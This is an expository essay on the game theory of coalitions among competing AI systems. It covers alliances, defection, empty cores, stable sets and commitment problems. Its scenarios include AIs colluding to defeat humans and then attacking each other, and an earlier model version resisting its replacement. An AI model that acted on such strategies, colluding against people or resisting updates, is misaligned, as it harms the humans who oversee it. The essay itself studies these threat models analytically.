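# The stability of coalitions among competing AI systems, and what defection implies for a world of many AI powers

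## What it means for a coalition of AI systems to be unstable

A coalition, or alliance, is a group of agents with separate goals that act together for a time. States form coalitions to win wars, and firms form them to keep prices high. Since at least 2008, people who think about advanced AI have discussed whether AI systems would also form coalitions and how long those coalitions would last.

The stability of AI coalitions matters only if there are several powerful systems. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative essay on the long-run future of AI, contrasts a world controlled by one AI with a world in which many AIs of roughly equal power compete and cooperate for a long period. Until recently, most discussion assumed the first. Here, an AI system, or a body it serves, is dominant if no coalition of the others can overcome it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general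 case a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

A multipolar world is one in which three or more independent powers can each affect the outcome. *The Polarity Problem*, in which the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether one power or many is likelier, uses the term more broadly, for any outcome with more than one superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability). But coalition politics requires at least three powers, because with only two, neither has anyone to ally with against the other. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism After the Cold War* (2000) that states in a world of more than two great powers rely on alliances as well as on their own efforts.

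Coalitions matter most when there are only a few AIs, though the upper limit is blurry, because one member's departure can then change who wins. The 2026 essay suggests using game theory to study an "oligopoly" of a few AIs, and the tools of economics and evolution to study a world with almost unlimited numbers of them.

### The claim and its rival

The claim is that AI systems with incompatible final goals may ally against a common enemy, but the alliance will not last because each expects the others to turn on it later. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, unlike the money, computing power or security it needs to achieve that goal.

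In the usual, deliberately silly illustration, one system aims only to make as many paperclips as possible, and another aims only to make as many pencils as possible. Humans stand in the way of both, so the two systems have a reason to work together. Once they win, their aims conflict, because any matter used for pencils cannot be used for paperclips. Both can foresee this from the start, so if surprise gives any advantage, each has a reason to attack the other before humans are completely defeated.

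An AI system defects when it leaves a coalition, or breaks a promise made to it, for its own gain. Defection can mean attacking an ally, but it can also be much quieter, such as revealing its partners' plans to human overseers and so earning their trust.

Goals can differ without being incompatible. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) defines competitive settings as those in which each party can reach its goal only if the others fail. The paperclip and pencil makers fit that description because neither ever has enough. Two systems whose goals merely differ, such as one that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to run a shipping line well, could divide the available resources and leave each other alone. A group of systems with separate goals is already a coalition, but betrayal looks inevitable only if those goals are also opposed and unlimited, as the argument for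 rapid breakdown usually assumes.

A rival view is that AI systems may be able to make agreements that people cannot. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge*, suggested that two AIs wanting to cooperate are like two corporations that can either sign a contract or merge, and that merging might suit AIs much better. His later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, concluded that AIs with this ability would not need human law to keep the peace among themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin*, where he expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

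Sceptics doubt that AIs could coordinate by reading each other's source code. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares this to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. In both cases the information is there, but nobody yet knows how to use it to tell whether the other party will keep a promise.

If coalitions of AI systems are unstable, people could hope to play the systems off against one another, and some systems might even side with humans against the strongest. That hope fails if the coalitions hold together. The systems' intelligence alone does not determine which will happen. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that strategic interaction often has several equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that no party can gain by abandoning alone. Mutual loyalty might be one and mutual betrayal another, and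 very capable agents could settle into either.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of why partners betray each other is the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two prisoners in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. In a version scored with points, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who reason correctly will both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Agreeing beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this, since each player would still score more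 by breaking the agreement.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose the two players meet repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again. A defector gains 2 extra points in the current round but loses 2 in every later one, so cooperating is better whenever the chance of another round is above one half. This is the usual reason business partners and neighbours mostly cooperate. The incentive is much weaker if a player can destroy its partner by defecting first, because there is then no later round to lose. For that reason, some writers treat the choice between attacking an AI ally and waiting as a one-off dilemma.

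The dilemma also leaves out most of a coalition's defining features. It has only two players, so no common enemy can hold them together and no outsider can offer one of them a better deal.

### Three things called stability

People who call a coalition or a world "stable" may mean that an alliance keeps its members, that more than one independent power survives, or that there is peace. Each of these can hold without the other two. Suppose three powers, A, B and C, each have a strength that a single number can express, and the stronger side wins any fight.

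| Round | A | B | C | Alliance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | B and C against A | 6 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | A and C against B | 7 to 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | A and B against C | 9 to 6 |

In every round the two weaker powers join against the strongest, which is called balancing. No alliance lasts more than one round. C drops B after the first, and A drops C after the second. All three powers still survive, even though the alliances alone would make this world look hopelessly unstable. They survive because partners switch readily, so whoever pulls ahead faces a stronger alliance.

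Now suppose B and C stay loyal in the first round and attack A with 6 against 4, destroying it. The alliance has succeeded completely, but only two powers remain. The world is no longer multipolar, and neither survivor can find a partner against the other.

Or suppose that A misjudges the third round and bandwagons, meaning it sides with the strongest system, C. Together they have 10 against B's 5, and they defeat B. A then has 4 against C's 6 and no possible allies left, so C is the single dominant system.

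Coalitions can be unstable in this sense with or without a war. The shifting alliances in the table might involve constant fighting, or a stronger combination might deter the leader every time just by forming. Europe had several great powers both during the Concert of Europe, the decades after Napoleon when they met regularly to settle disputes, and in 1914, when they went to war.

In a 1993 article, Waltz distinguished between how durable an international system is and how peaceful it is. According to a reader's notes on *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (2021), he held that a multipolar world is prone to war but extremely durable, because several powers remain after almost any event, with the Second World War the one exception. He considered a world of two powers less durable but more peaceful, because each has fewer others to watch. Other political scientists include both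 durability and peace in their definition of stability. A well-known definition counts a system as stable only if no nation becomes dominant, most members survive and no large war breaks out. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020), who reviewed research on the stability of the international system, found that theorists reached opposite conclusions about the same problems, and attributed this to their starting assumptions and simplified models. A theorist's definition of stability is surely one of those assumptions.

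All three kinds of stability could hold among AI systems while people lost all control. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) considers AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human-level ability or better) that deal with each other by consent and keep each other in check. The same systems might act toward humans like a government with no checks on its power.

### Which systems have separate goals

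Some people doubt that AI systems have goals at all. Participants disagreed about this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in which experts respond over several rounds). One attributed the harm to human values imprinted in the model and denied that an AI has goals of its own. Another would speak of a goal whenever a system carries out actions that its users did not intend, however the goal came about. The second usage is enough for studying coalitions, because if a system steadily steers toward some result and works around obstacles, other systems have to plan for that, whatever is going on inside it.

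Separate goals could arise from how AI systems are trained. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards a system for its behavior but leaves the reasons for that behavior largely unknown. Two systems could therefore earn the same rewards in training and end up with different goals.

Systems built by different developers are the clearest case. They are trained differently, and their owners usually compete. But commercial rivalry is a poor guide to the systems' own goals, since two rival companies might train for nearly the same thing. The 2026 essay on AI polytheism adds that AIs might exchange parts of their learned parameters, much as bacteria swap genes, which could make separately built systems more alike over time.

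Even successive versions of one system, with the same developer and name, may have different goals. An update fixes errors and adds knowledge, but the developer may also change what the training rewards. For example, a trading system's first version might pursue the highest volume of sales and its second the highest profit. To the first version, the second is a more capable replacement with the wrong goal. The first version has a reason to resist the update before it arrives if it cares about sales after its own retirement, but not if it cares only about finishing today's task.

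Copies of one system are a different case, because they may not be separate agents. Suppose a thousand copies all want there to be more paperclips in the world. Each copy values a paperclip equally, whichever copy makes it. No copy can gain by cheating the rest, so they have no need for a coalition agreement and are better described as one agent in many places. The blogger xuenay (2016) discusses AIs that one actor creates with shared goals, which might put the group's interest above any individual interest, and asks how anyone would tell many collaborating AIs from one AI with many subunits. The answer often makes no difference to the balance of power, because the copies count as one power either way.

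That conclusion depends on how the goal is worded. If each copy wants its own reward, or serves its own customer, identical copies can have opposed goals, as when one bargains for the buyer of a house and the other for the seller. They may still find cooperation easier than strangers would. Oesterheld describes an argument that some decision theorists make for this, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. In a prisoner's dilemma between sufficiently similar players, the reasoning that leads one to its choice will probably lead the other to the same choice. The only realistic outcomes are then mutual cooperation, at 3 points each, and mutual defection, at 1 point each, so cooperation is better. In the discussion of *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, however, a sceptic denied that cooperating is trivial "even with a near-copy of yourself". Copies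 also become less similar as they receive different instructions and build up different memories.

A sensible test is whether one system can gain at another's expense, with each judging gains and losses by its own measure. If not, even impressive cooperation between them is very weak evidence about coalitions.

### Kinds of evidence

Game theory can show exactly which assumptions make an alliance fail, such as that members can strike first or that no promise binds them, but not which of those assumptions will be true of AI systems. The history of states and cartels shows how often real allies betrayed each other when the stakes were high, but those allies were human organisations that could not copy themselves or let an ally inspect their reasoning.

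In laboratory experiments with people, researchers can change one condition at a time and observe the effect on loyalty, but the stakes are small and the games are short. Researchers can run the same kind of game with language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions and messages. These experiments test AI directly, but the experimenter usually assigns the goals, the models have learned from human writing about alliances and betrayal, and results from one generation of models may not apply to the next.

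Cooperation among AI systems in real markets and live incidents is the closest thing to the coalition behaviour in question, because nobody staged it as a test of loyalty. There are few such cases, and each requires checking whether the systems had separate goals or were copies of one model working on the same task.

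## Game theory of why a winning coalition can be outbid

Adding a third player to a game like the prisoner's dilemma lets a partner leave for a better offer. Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, want a prize worth 1, such as a stock of computing power. Any two can take the whole prize and divide it as they like, leaving the third with nothing. Game theorists call this the three-player majority game. It doesn't require equally strong systems. With the strengths of 4, 3 and 3 from the earlier table, any two still outweigh the third, so A's extra strength gives it no advantage in this game.

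Cooperative game theory starts from what each group could obtain by acting together. It assumes that partners carry out the deal they finally strike, but until then any partner can leave for a better offer. Enforceable contracts alone would not guarantee that the bargaining succeeds.

Suppose A and B agree to take half each, leaving C with nothing. Any share would be a gain for C, so it offers B more than half to switch sides, which gives A a reason to make a counteroffer.

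| Step | Offer | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A and B split the prize | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | C offers B 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A offers C 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | B offers A 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At every step, both members of the new pair do better than before. After three steps, each system has deserted one partner and been deserted by the other, and all three are back where they began.

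### Why every division invites a better offer

Perhaps the systems chose bad divisions, and a better one would stop the bidding. The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on for all its members by breaking away. If the core contains any division, the systems can settle on it.

No division of the prize is stable in the three-player majority game, where any two players can take the whole prize. Let the prize be 1, and let players A, B and C receive shares a, b and c. A and B will accept the division only if a + b is at least 1, since they could take 1 by themselves. For the same reason, b + c and a + c must each be at least 1. Adding the three conditions counts every share twice, so 2(a + b + c) must be at least 3. The shares would therefore have to total at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1. Even an equal three-way split fails, because any two players hold two-thirds between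 them and could take the whole prize.

The core can be empty even when leaving a player out reduces the total value. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example in which a player alone gets nothing, any pair gets 3/4, and all three together get 1. If a pair breaks away from an equal three-way split, a quarter of the total value is lost, but each member of the pair can get 0.375 instead of a third. To prevent every such defection, each pair must receive at least 3/4 between them. Since each player belongs to two of the three pairs, this requires a total of at least 1.125, which is more than the 1 available.

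### How the number of players matters

When the players are identical, the core is non-empty if and only if no smaller group earns more per head than the whole. If no group does, an equal division is safe, because nobody can offer a group of members more than they already have. A reply on Economics Stack Exchange, under *If the players are symmetric and the core is nonempty*, gives this half of the argument. If groups of some size do earn more per head, then however the players divide the total, at least one group of that size receives no more per head than the average across all players, so its members can all gain by leaving.

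If n is odd, a bare majority of n players has (n + 1)/2 members. If any such majority can seize a prize of 1, the coalition of all n players must be worth at least n divided by (n + 1)/2, or 2n/(n + 1), for no majority to gain by leaving.

| Players | Bare majority | Least that full cooperation must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 101 | 51 | 1.98 |

The bar rises with the number of players but never reaches 2, because a majority always contains more than half of them. Going from three players to seven adds 0.25, and going from seven to a million adds less than that. By this measure, a coalition of seventy AI systems is not much harder to hold together than a coalition of seven.

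*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) considers an outside party that wants everyone to cooperate and adds to the prize on condition that nobody leaves. The smallest payment that works is called the cost of stability, and it measures the shortfall. In the majority game it is 0.5 with three players and 0.75 with seven.

Under their formula, the share of players a coalition needs can also matter more than the number of players. If winning takes two-thirds of them, full cooperation must be worth 1.5, whether there are three players or three hundred. If winning takes all of them, full cooperation needs no extra value. If any player could seize 1 alone, full cooperation among n players would have to be worth n.

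The ceiling of 2 also depends on every majority being as good as any other. Suppose instead that there are seven players and only seven trios that can each win a prize worth 1, arranged so that any two trios share exactly one member and each player belongs to three trios. To keep a trio from leaving, its members' shares must total at least 1. Adding these totals across all seven trios gives at least 7 and counts each player's share three times, so full cooperation must be worth at least 7/3, or about 2.33, compared with 1.75 for bare majorities of seven. Bachrach and colleagues prove that when separate groups never lose by merging, the amount needed to keep all n players together can reach roughly the square root of n times what the full coalition is worth, but no more. A few AI systems with the right mix of abilities could therefore make a large coalition harder to hold together than a head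 count would suggest.

### Large gains from cooperation

In the majority game, two players can already take the whole prize, so they don't need the third, and admitting it would mean sharing the same prize with one more player.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied convex games, in which a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, use an example in which a lone player gets 0, any pair gets 3 and all three get 6. The first player to arrive adds nothing, and the second and third add 3 each. If the three divide the 6 equally, any two have 4 between them and would get only 3 by leaving. Any division of the 6 that gives nobody more than 3 is in the core, meaning that no group could do better by leaving.

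Every convex game has a non-empty core. Lining the players up in any order and giving each one what it adds to those ahead of it produces a safe division. But a game can have a safe division without being convex. Suppose any two players can still take 1, and cooperation among all three is worth 1.5. The second player in line adds 1 and the third adds only 0.5, so the game is not convex, yet giving each player 0.5 is safe. No other division is safe, so the bidding would restart if one player insisted on 0.51.

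The game AI systems would be playing depends largely on what they want. The paperclip and pencil makers are fighting over a fixed stock of matter, so once an alliance is strong enough to win, each extra partner leaves less for the others. Systems that need one another's skills, or that want different things, could be much closer to Shapley's case.

### Vetoes and the cost of leaving

A player has a veto if no coalition can win without it. Suppose a coalition of players A, B and C needs a combined strength of 6 to win. If their strengths are 4, 3 and 3, any two of them can win, so nobody has a veto. If their strengths are 5, 3 and 2, A has a veto because B and C together have only 5.

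When a coalition gets either the whole prize or nothing, the core is empty unless somebody has a veto, as Bachrach and colleagues note. If somebody does, the only stable divisions give everything to the players with vetoes. Suppose A has a veto and needs either B or C as a partner. If A keeps 0.9 and gives B 0.1, C, which has nothing, would accept 0.05 to take B's place. B can then offer to accept even less, and the two bid each other down to zero. B and C cannot overcome A even together, so A is already a single dominant system, though it still needs one of them to collect the prize.

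A less drastic remedy is to penalize leaving. If the three players in the majority game divide the prize equally, any pair could gain one-third of the prize by breaking away, so a penalty of one-third on the pair is enough to stop it. If A and B split the prize in half, B and the excluded C hold half of it between them and could have all of it, so the penalty must be at least one-half. The "epsilon-core" is the set of divisions that survive when no group will leave for a gain of epsilon or less.

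Defecting can also worsen a group's later prospects. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2012) describes a repeated majority game whose core is empty in every period taken on its own. A group that breaks away must then continue without the other players, and any majority it can still form is worth at most a quarter of what it was worth before. As a result, some sequences of divisions are safe from breakaways, however much or little the players care about the future. AI systems that shared data centres, or that had spent a long time checking each other's reliability, might face similar losses if they defected, but systems that could find and check a new partner almost instantly would not.

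### Why a two-way split can persist

The cycle of offers began with an even split between A and B, which C broke up by offering B 0.6. B gave up a secure 0.5 to accept, but one step later A took C away, leaving B with nothing.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory of such games in 1944, built this idea into their own definition of a solution. A better offer counts against a division only if the offer could itself last. They defined a stable set as a collection of divisions with two properties:

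- No division in the collection can be outbid by another division in it.
- Every division outside the collection can be outbid by one inside it.

In the majority game, the three possible half-and-half splits form a stable set. Moving from a split between A and B to one between B and C benefits only C, since B gets 0.5 either way and has no reason to agree. In any other division, at least two players get less than half, and those two can join up, take half each and both gain. C's offer of 0.6 to B fails for this reason, since it leaves A with 0 and C with 0.4.

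An alliance of two can persist even though the core is empty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a "standard of behavior", like a social convention. Once everyone expects winners to share equally, a partner that accepts more than half gives the other two players a reason to ally against it. The theory doesn't determine which two players ally, and the one left out may be just as strong as the others.

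Stable sets also have weaknesses. One is that a game can have many stable sets, as the majority game does. In some of them, one player receives a fixed amount below one-half, and the other two can divide the remainder in any way. That could describe a world in which two AI systems give a third a fixed share indefinitely, but the theory gives no reason to expect that convention over equal sharing. Another weakness is that a game may have no stable set. In 1968 the mathematician William Lucas found a ten-player game without one, even though its core is non-empty.

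### Looking several moves ahead

In 1974, the economist John Harsanyi pointed out that a player might make an offer that a later offer will overturn, because it wants the outcome that follows. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had overlooked this when they dismissed such offers. In the cycle, C starts with nothing but ends up with 0.5 if the bidding stops after A turns to C on equal terms.

Harsanyi proposed that players judge each move by the outcome it eventually leads to. One outcome farsightedly dominates another if a chain of moves leads from the second to the first, and every coalition that moves prefers the final outcome to its position just before moving. Ray and Vohra show that the half-and-half splits are also stable under this definition. Only C would gain from replacing the split between A and B with another half-and-half split, but C cannot break up the pair alone, and neither A nor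 B would gain by helping.

Ray and Vohra also had to repair Harsanyi's definition, which let a departing group dictate how the players it left behind would divide their share. In the game where a pair gets 3 and all three players together get 6, this ruled out the equal division of 2 each, even though any two players already get 4 between them and would get only 3 by leaving. Once Ray and Vohra stopped departing groups from deciding how the others divide their share, the equal division was stable again.

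How much protection foresight gives depends on what players expect of each other. Harsanyi's players are optimists who make a move if some chain of later moves ends well for them. The economist Michael Chwe's 1994 rule is more cautious. Under it, a position survives if every move away from it could end with at least one of the movers no better off. Dutta and Vohra (2016), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, use two small games to show that either rule can mislead. In both games, player 1 can keep a secure payoff of 1 or give it up and let player 2 choose the outcome.

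| | First choice open to player 2 | Second choice open to player 2 | What player 1 should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 10 for player 1, 10 for player 2 | 0 for player 1, 20 for player 2 | Stay |
| Game 2 | 10 for player 1, 20 for player 2 | 0 for player 1, 10 for player 2 | Move |

In the first game, player 2 will obviously take the 20, but Harsanyi's rule still has player 1 move because an outcome of 10 is possible. In the second game, player 2 does best by choosing the outcome that gives player 1 the 10, but Chwe's rule treats staying put as stable because an outcome of 0 is possible. Dutta and Vohra instead require all players to share one expectation about what follows each position, and each coalition to make the best move open to it. The half-and-half splits in the majority game also meet this stricter test.

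The general theory is less settled. Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, argued that a broad class of farsighted stable sets is unaffected when coalitions must choose their best moves. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a key step in the proof and a condition that repairs it. Chander proved that a different version of the farsighted stable set exists for three-player games in which groups never lose by merging, whether or not the core is empty.

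Foresight does not make every alliance stable, though. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, partners cannot bargain over their shares. If A and B pair up, A gets 3 and B gets 2. If B and C pair up, B gets 3 and C gets 2. If C and A pair up, C gets 3 and A gets 2. A player left alone gets nothing. In every pair, the player getting 2 would get 3 with the outsider, who would accept because it otherwise gets nothing. This game has no stable set, farsighted or otherwise. The half-and-half split held because B would have done no better with C than with A. AI systems that strongly prefer particular partners, and cannot compensate each other for the difference, may also have no stable set of alliances.

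Foresight can even make a division of wealth less secure if the winner of one attack can use the gains in the next. Dutta and Vohra consider a game in which wealth is power and a richer group can rob a poorer one. With wealth of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the richest player can rob one of the others while the third stands aside, and then rob the third. A farsighted player will do this, though one that looks only one step ahead might leave the division alone. The only farsightedly stable divisions give everything to one player or half each to two.

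### What an empty core leaves open

*Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* describes a game with an empty core as "inherently unstable", because some group always has a motive to leave. That is too strong as a prediction, since B had such a motive when C offered it 0.6 and would have been foolish to act on it.

When the core is empty, some coalition could do better by rejecting any given division, but it won't necessarily do so, or do so soon. The definition of the core leaves out time and the effort of finding partners and making offers. The same majority game could therefore describe a parliament that changes its government every month or one that keeps the same government for twenty years. AI systems could probably exchange offers much faster than politicians do, which would shorten each step in a cycle of changing coalitions. They could also work out the next step before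 accepting an offer, in which case the cycle might never start.

Whether the core is empty can also depend on how outsiders would respond to a breakaway. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies bargaining among agents with different values, including games in which each agent's action contributes separately to everyone's payoff. If a breakaway group assumes the others will respond in the way that hurts it most, these games always have a division that no group would gain by leaving. If the others would go back to pursuing their own goals, the core can be empty. In one three-player example, the third player benefits when the other two each pursue their own goals and loses when they cooperate with each other. The claim that AI coalitions must break up because the core is empty therefore requires a further assumption about how the others would respond.

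Tests of single departures cannot settle the question either, because the core concerns agents that leave together. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examined whether any one language-model agent would rather switch groups.

The cycle of offers also requires that the system left with nothing after each step survive to make the next offer. If A and B can destroy C, the bidding stops.

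## Game theory of allies that can eliminate each other

Two allies that can destroy each other must choose whether to attack or wait, a choice that the majority game leaves out. Suppose two AI systems are secretly building strength together until they can defeat humans, after which they will fight each other for control. The illustrative numbers below are each system's percentage chance of ending up in control, with the first system's chance given first. Where the two total less than 100, humans or another AI system may win instead.

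| | Second system waits | Second system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First system waits | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| First system attacks | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking raises a system's chance from 50 to 51 percent if its partner waits, and from 10 to 20 percent if its partner attacks. Both therefore attack, and each has a 20 percent chance instead of the 50 percent it would have if both waited.

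This result depends on a difference of one percentage point. A system that launches a surprise attack gets a head start on its partner but loses the partner's help against humans. If that loss cut the attacker's chance of success from 51 to 49 percent, a system that trusted its partner to wait would do better by waiting too. Mutual waiting and mutual attack would then both be equilibria.

Repetition has a large effect here because the temptation to attack is so small. Suppose the numbers are points scored in each round, and each system waits until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. An attacker gains 1 point now and loses 30 in each later round, since it gets 20 instead of 50. If d is the chance of another round, the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d). Waiting is therefore at least as good as attacking when 30d/(1 − d) is at least 1, which means d is at least 1/31,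 or about 3%. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the chance had to be at least 50%. If a lone attacker got 70 points instead of 51, it would have to be at least 40%.

### When the victim cannot hit back

The 3% figure assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose instead that a first strike sometimes destroys the victim, leaving the attacker to score 100 in every later round as the sole survivor. If the victim survives, the two fight on at 20 points each.

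| Chance that a first strike destroys the victim | Attacker's average score in each later round | Chance of another round needed to sustain waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3% |
| 10% | 28 | 4% |
| 20% | 36 | 7% |
| 30% | 44 | 14% |
| 37.5% or more | 50 or more | No chance is high enough |

Above 37.5%, a longer future makes attacking more attractive, because the survivor has more rounds in which to enjoy its victory.

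If the victim is gone, only a third party can punish the attacker. That third party would be another AI system. It doesn't need to care about the victim, and may even want to destroy both of the others, as long as it has its own reasons to stop the attacker. If a third system destroys any attacker with chance r, then under the original percentages a lone attacker's chance of control falls to 51(1 − r)%, which is less than 50% once r exceeds about 2%. A system that expects its partner to attack would still do better by attacking, unless r exceeds 50%. A small outside threat can therefore keep peace between partners that trust each other, but it does little to deter partners that already expect betrayal.

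### Why a deal that suits both allies may fail

Fighting usually destroys things that both sides could have used. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions rational states could find a settlement that both prefer to a risky and costly war.

A simple model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows why. Two states dispute a territory worth 1. War eliminates the loser and destroys, say, a tenth of the territory. If the stronger state has a 0.8 chance of winning, its expected value from fighting is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The weaker state can offer it 0.72 and keep 0.28, which is more than the 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, that the weaker state could expect from fighting.

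Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might fight. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to exaggerate them. Or the two sides may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer a deal to war, but one will later have reason to break the deal.

Suppose two allied AI systems share resources worth 1 in each of ten periods. One would win a war with probability 0.6 now but only 0.3 from the next period on, perhaps because its partner is about to gain a much larger data centre. Each side loses 0.1 in a war, and the winner takes all the resources from then on.

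- War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.1, or 5.9, to the declining system.
- War now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1, or 3.9, to the rising one.
- Peace produces 10 in total, so a division of 6 and 4 would be better for both.

The rising system can give its partner at most 1 in the first period, because only 1 is available then. It would have to hand over the other 5 after the balance of power has shifted. By then it could get 0.7 × 9 − 0.1, or 6.2, by fighting, so it would leave its partner no more than 2.8 of the remaining 9. The declining system can therefore get at most 3.8 from peace but expects 5.9 from war, so it attacks now, although both systems know that a better deal exists.

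*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that the rising side would like to guarantee its future restraint and the declining side would like to accept the guarantee. But both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising side was dominant. This problem exists even if the rising side is neither dishonest nor aggressive today.

Whether peace is possible depends heavily on how fast power shifts. Peace could still match the value of war if the declining system's chance of winning fell no lower than about 0.53 in the second period. Even the full fall from 0.6 to 0.3 need not cause war if it is spread evenly over the ten periods, because the chance would still be about 0.57 in the second period and peace could be worth up to 6.2. With the sudden fall, the cost of war to each side would have to rise from 0.1 to 1.15, more than a whole period's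 resources, before peace became possible.

Powell finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind three kinds of conflict:

- A preventive war, as in the example, happens because one side is declining.
- A pre-emptive attack happens because striking first gives an advantage, as in the attack-or-wait table.
- Other wars happen because the thing in dispute will itself change who is stronger.

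Allied AI systems could face all of these at once. A partner that wins more of a defeated enemy's computing power could use it to demand the rest. New versions of a system could also shift the balance of power between allies much faster than economic growth shifts it between states. The slower-growing partner has the stronger motive to attack, even if it is the friendlier of the two.

Better information would not solve this problem, because both systems in the example already know all the numbers. Powell criticises explanations of war that rely on uncertainty alone, partly because opponents in long civil wars usually know each other's strength and resolve after a few years but keep fighting. AI systems that could inspect each other closely might avoid wars caused by bluffing, but to avoid a preventive war they would also need a way to bind the rising partner to its promise.

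Powell treats indivisibility as another commitment problem rather than a separate cause of conflict. Two systems that both want something that can't be divided could draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser may reject the result if it can still attack.

He also describes another cause of war, the resources spent on deterrence. Suppose two equally strong AI systems share the payoffs from the ten periods, with no shift in power coming. Each expects 5 from peace and 4.9 from war. If guarding against the other reduces each system's payoff by 0.02 per period, peace is worth 4.8, and both would rather fight. Allies that need to watch each other indefinitely may therefore fight even when neither is falling behind.

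*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that commitment problems are the larger danger. The two-player version of this reasoning assumes that the winner of the war has nobody else to fear. Under that assumption, the usual pessimism about coalitions of AI systems looks justified.

### Coalitions that hold because smaller ones would split

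The economist Gordon Tullock expected a military junta to shrink to one man, as its members plotted against each other and the losers dropped out. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled a similar process in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) and found that it can stop well before only one member is left.

In their model, each player has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can eliminate everyone else, with little or no loss to itself. The survivors then share the prize in proportion to their power. Each player therefore wants the rest of the ruling group to have as little power as possible, but cares more about staying in the group. Promises are not binding, and eliminated players never return.

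A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and safe from a further split. For example, if three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, none can win alone, because even the strongest has 5 against the other two's combined 7. Any pair could expel the third player but would then split, so the coalition of all three is self-enforcing.

| First move | What follows |
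|---|---|
| 4 and 5 eliminate 3 | 5 eliminates 4 |
| 3 and 5 eliminate 4 | 5 eliminates 3 |
| 3 and 4 eliminate 5 | 4 eliminates 3 |

In any coalition of two, the weaker member would lose everything to the stronger, so it refuses to join. The player with strength 4 keeps the player with strength 3 alive because it has no other protection against the player with strength 5. Each player would betray the others if it safely could, and the coalition of three holds because all of them know this.

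Fear of later betrayal also underlies the argument for rapid breakdown. It gives each of two allies a reason to attack first, but among three allies it can give each a reason to refuse to join an attack. This trio also has an empty core in the majority game, meaning that however the gains are divided, some pair could do better by leaving. A player that leaves enjoys the gain only briefly, though, because it is then one of two allies that each have a reason to attack first.

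If a fourth player with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22. The original three hold 12 of that, more than half, and they know their coalition will hold afterwards, so they eliminate the new player. It cannot save itself by recruiting one or two of them, because it is stronger than any two combined and could eliminate its helpers next.

If humans are the player with 10, the AI coalition defeats them and then stays together. Humans do much better if they are the player with 3 in the original trio, because the AI system with 4 needs them as protection against the one with 5.

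When players have nearly equal power, self-enforcing coalitions have 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on members, each size being one more than double the last. A pair does not hold together because the slightly stronger member can eliminate the other. Three players hold together because only a pair could expel anyone, and no pair holds together. Four, five or six players do not, because some group of three has more than half the power and would hold together after expelling the rest. With seven players, no group of three has more than half the power, and no group of four, five or six holds together, so all seven do.

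| Nearly equal players at the start | Players who remain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 14 | 7 |
| 15 to 30 | 15 |

In this model, a coalition of seven AI systems can last indefinitely, but two accidents can reduce it to a single dominant system. If an accident shuts down one of the seven, three of the remaining six can safely eliminate the other three. If another accident then shuts down one of those three, the stronger of the last two eliminates the other.

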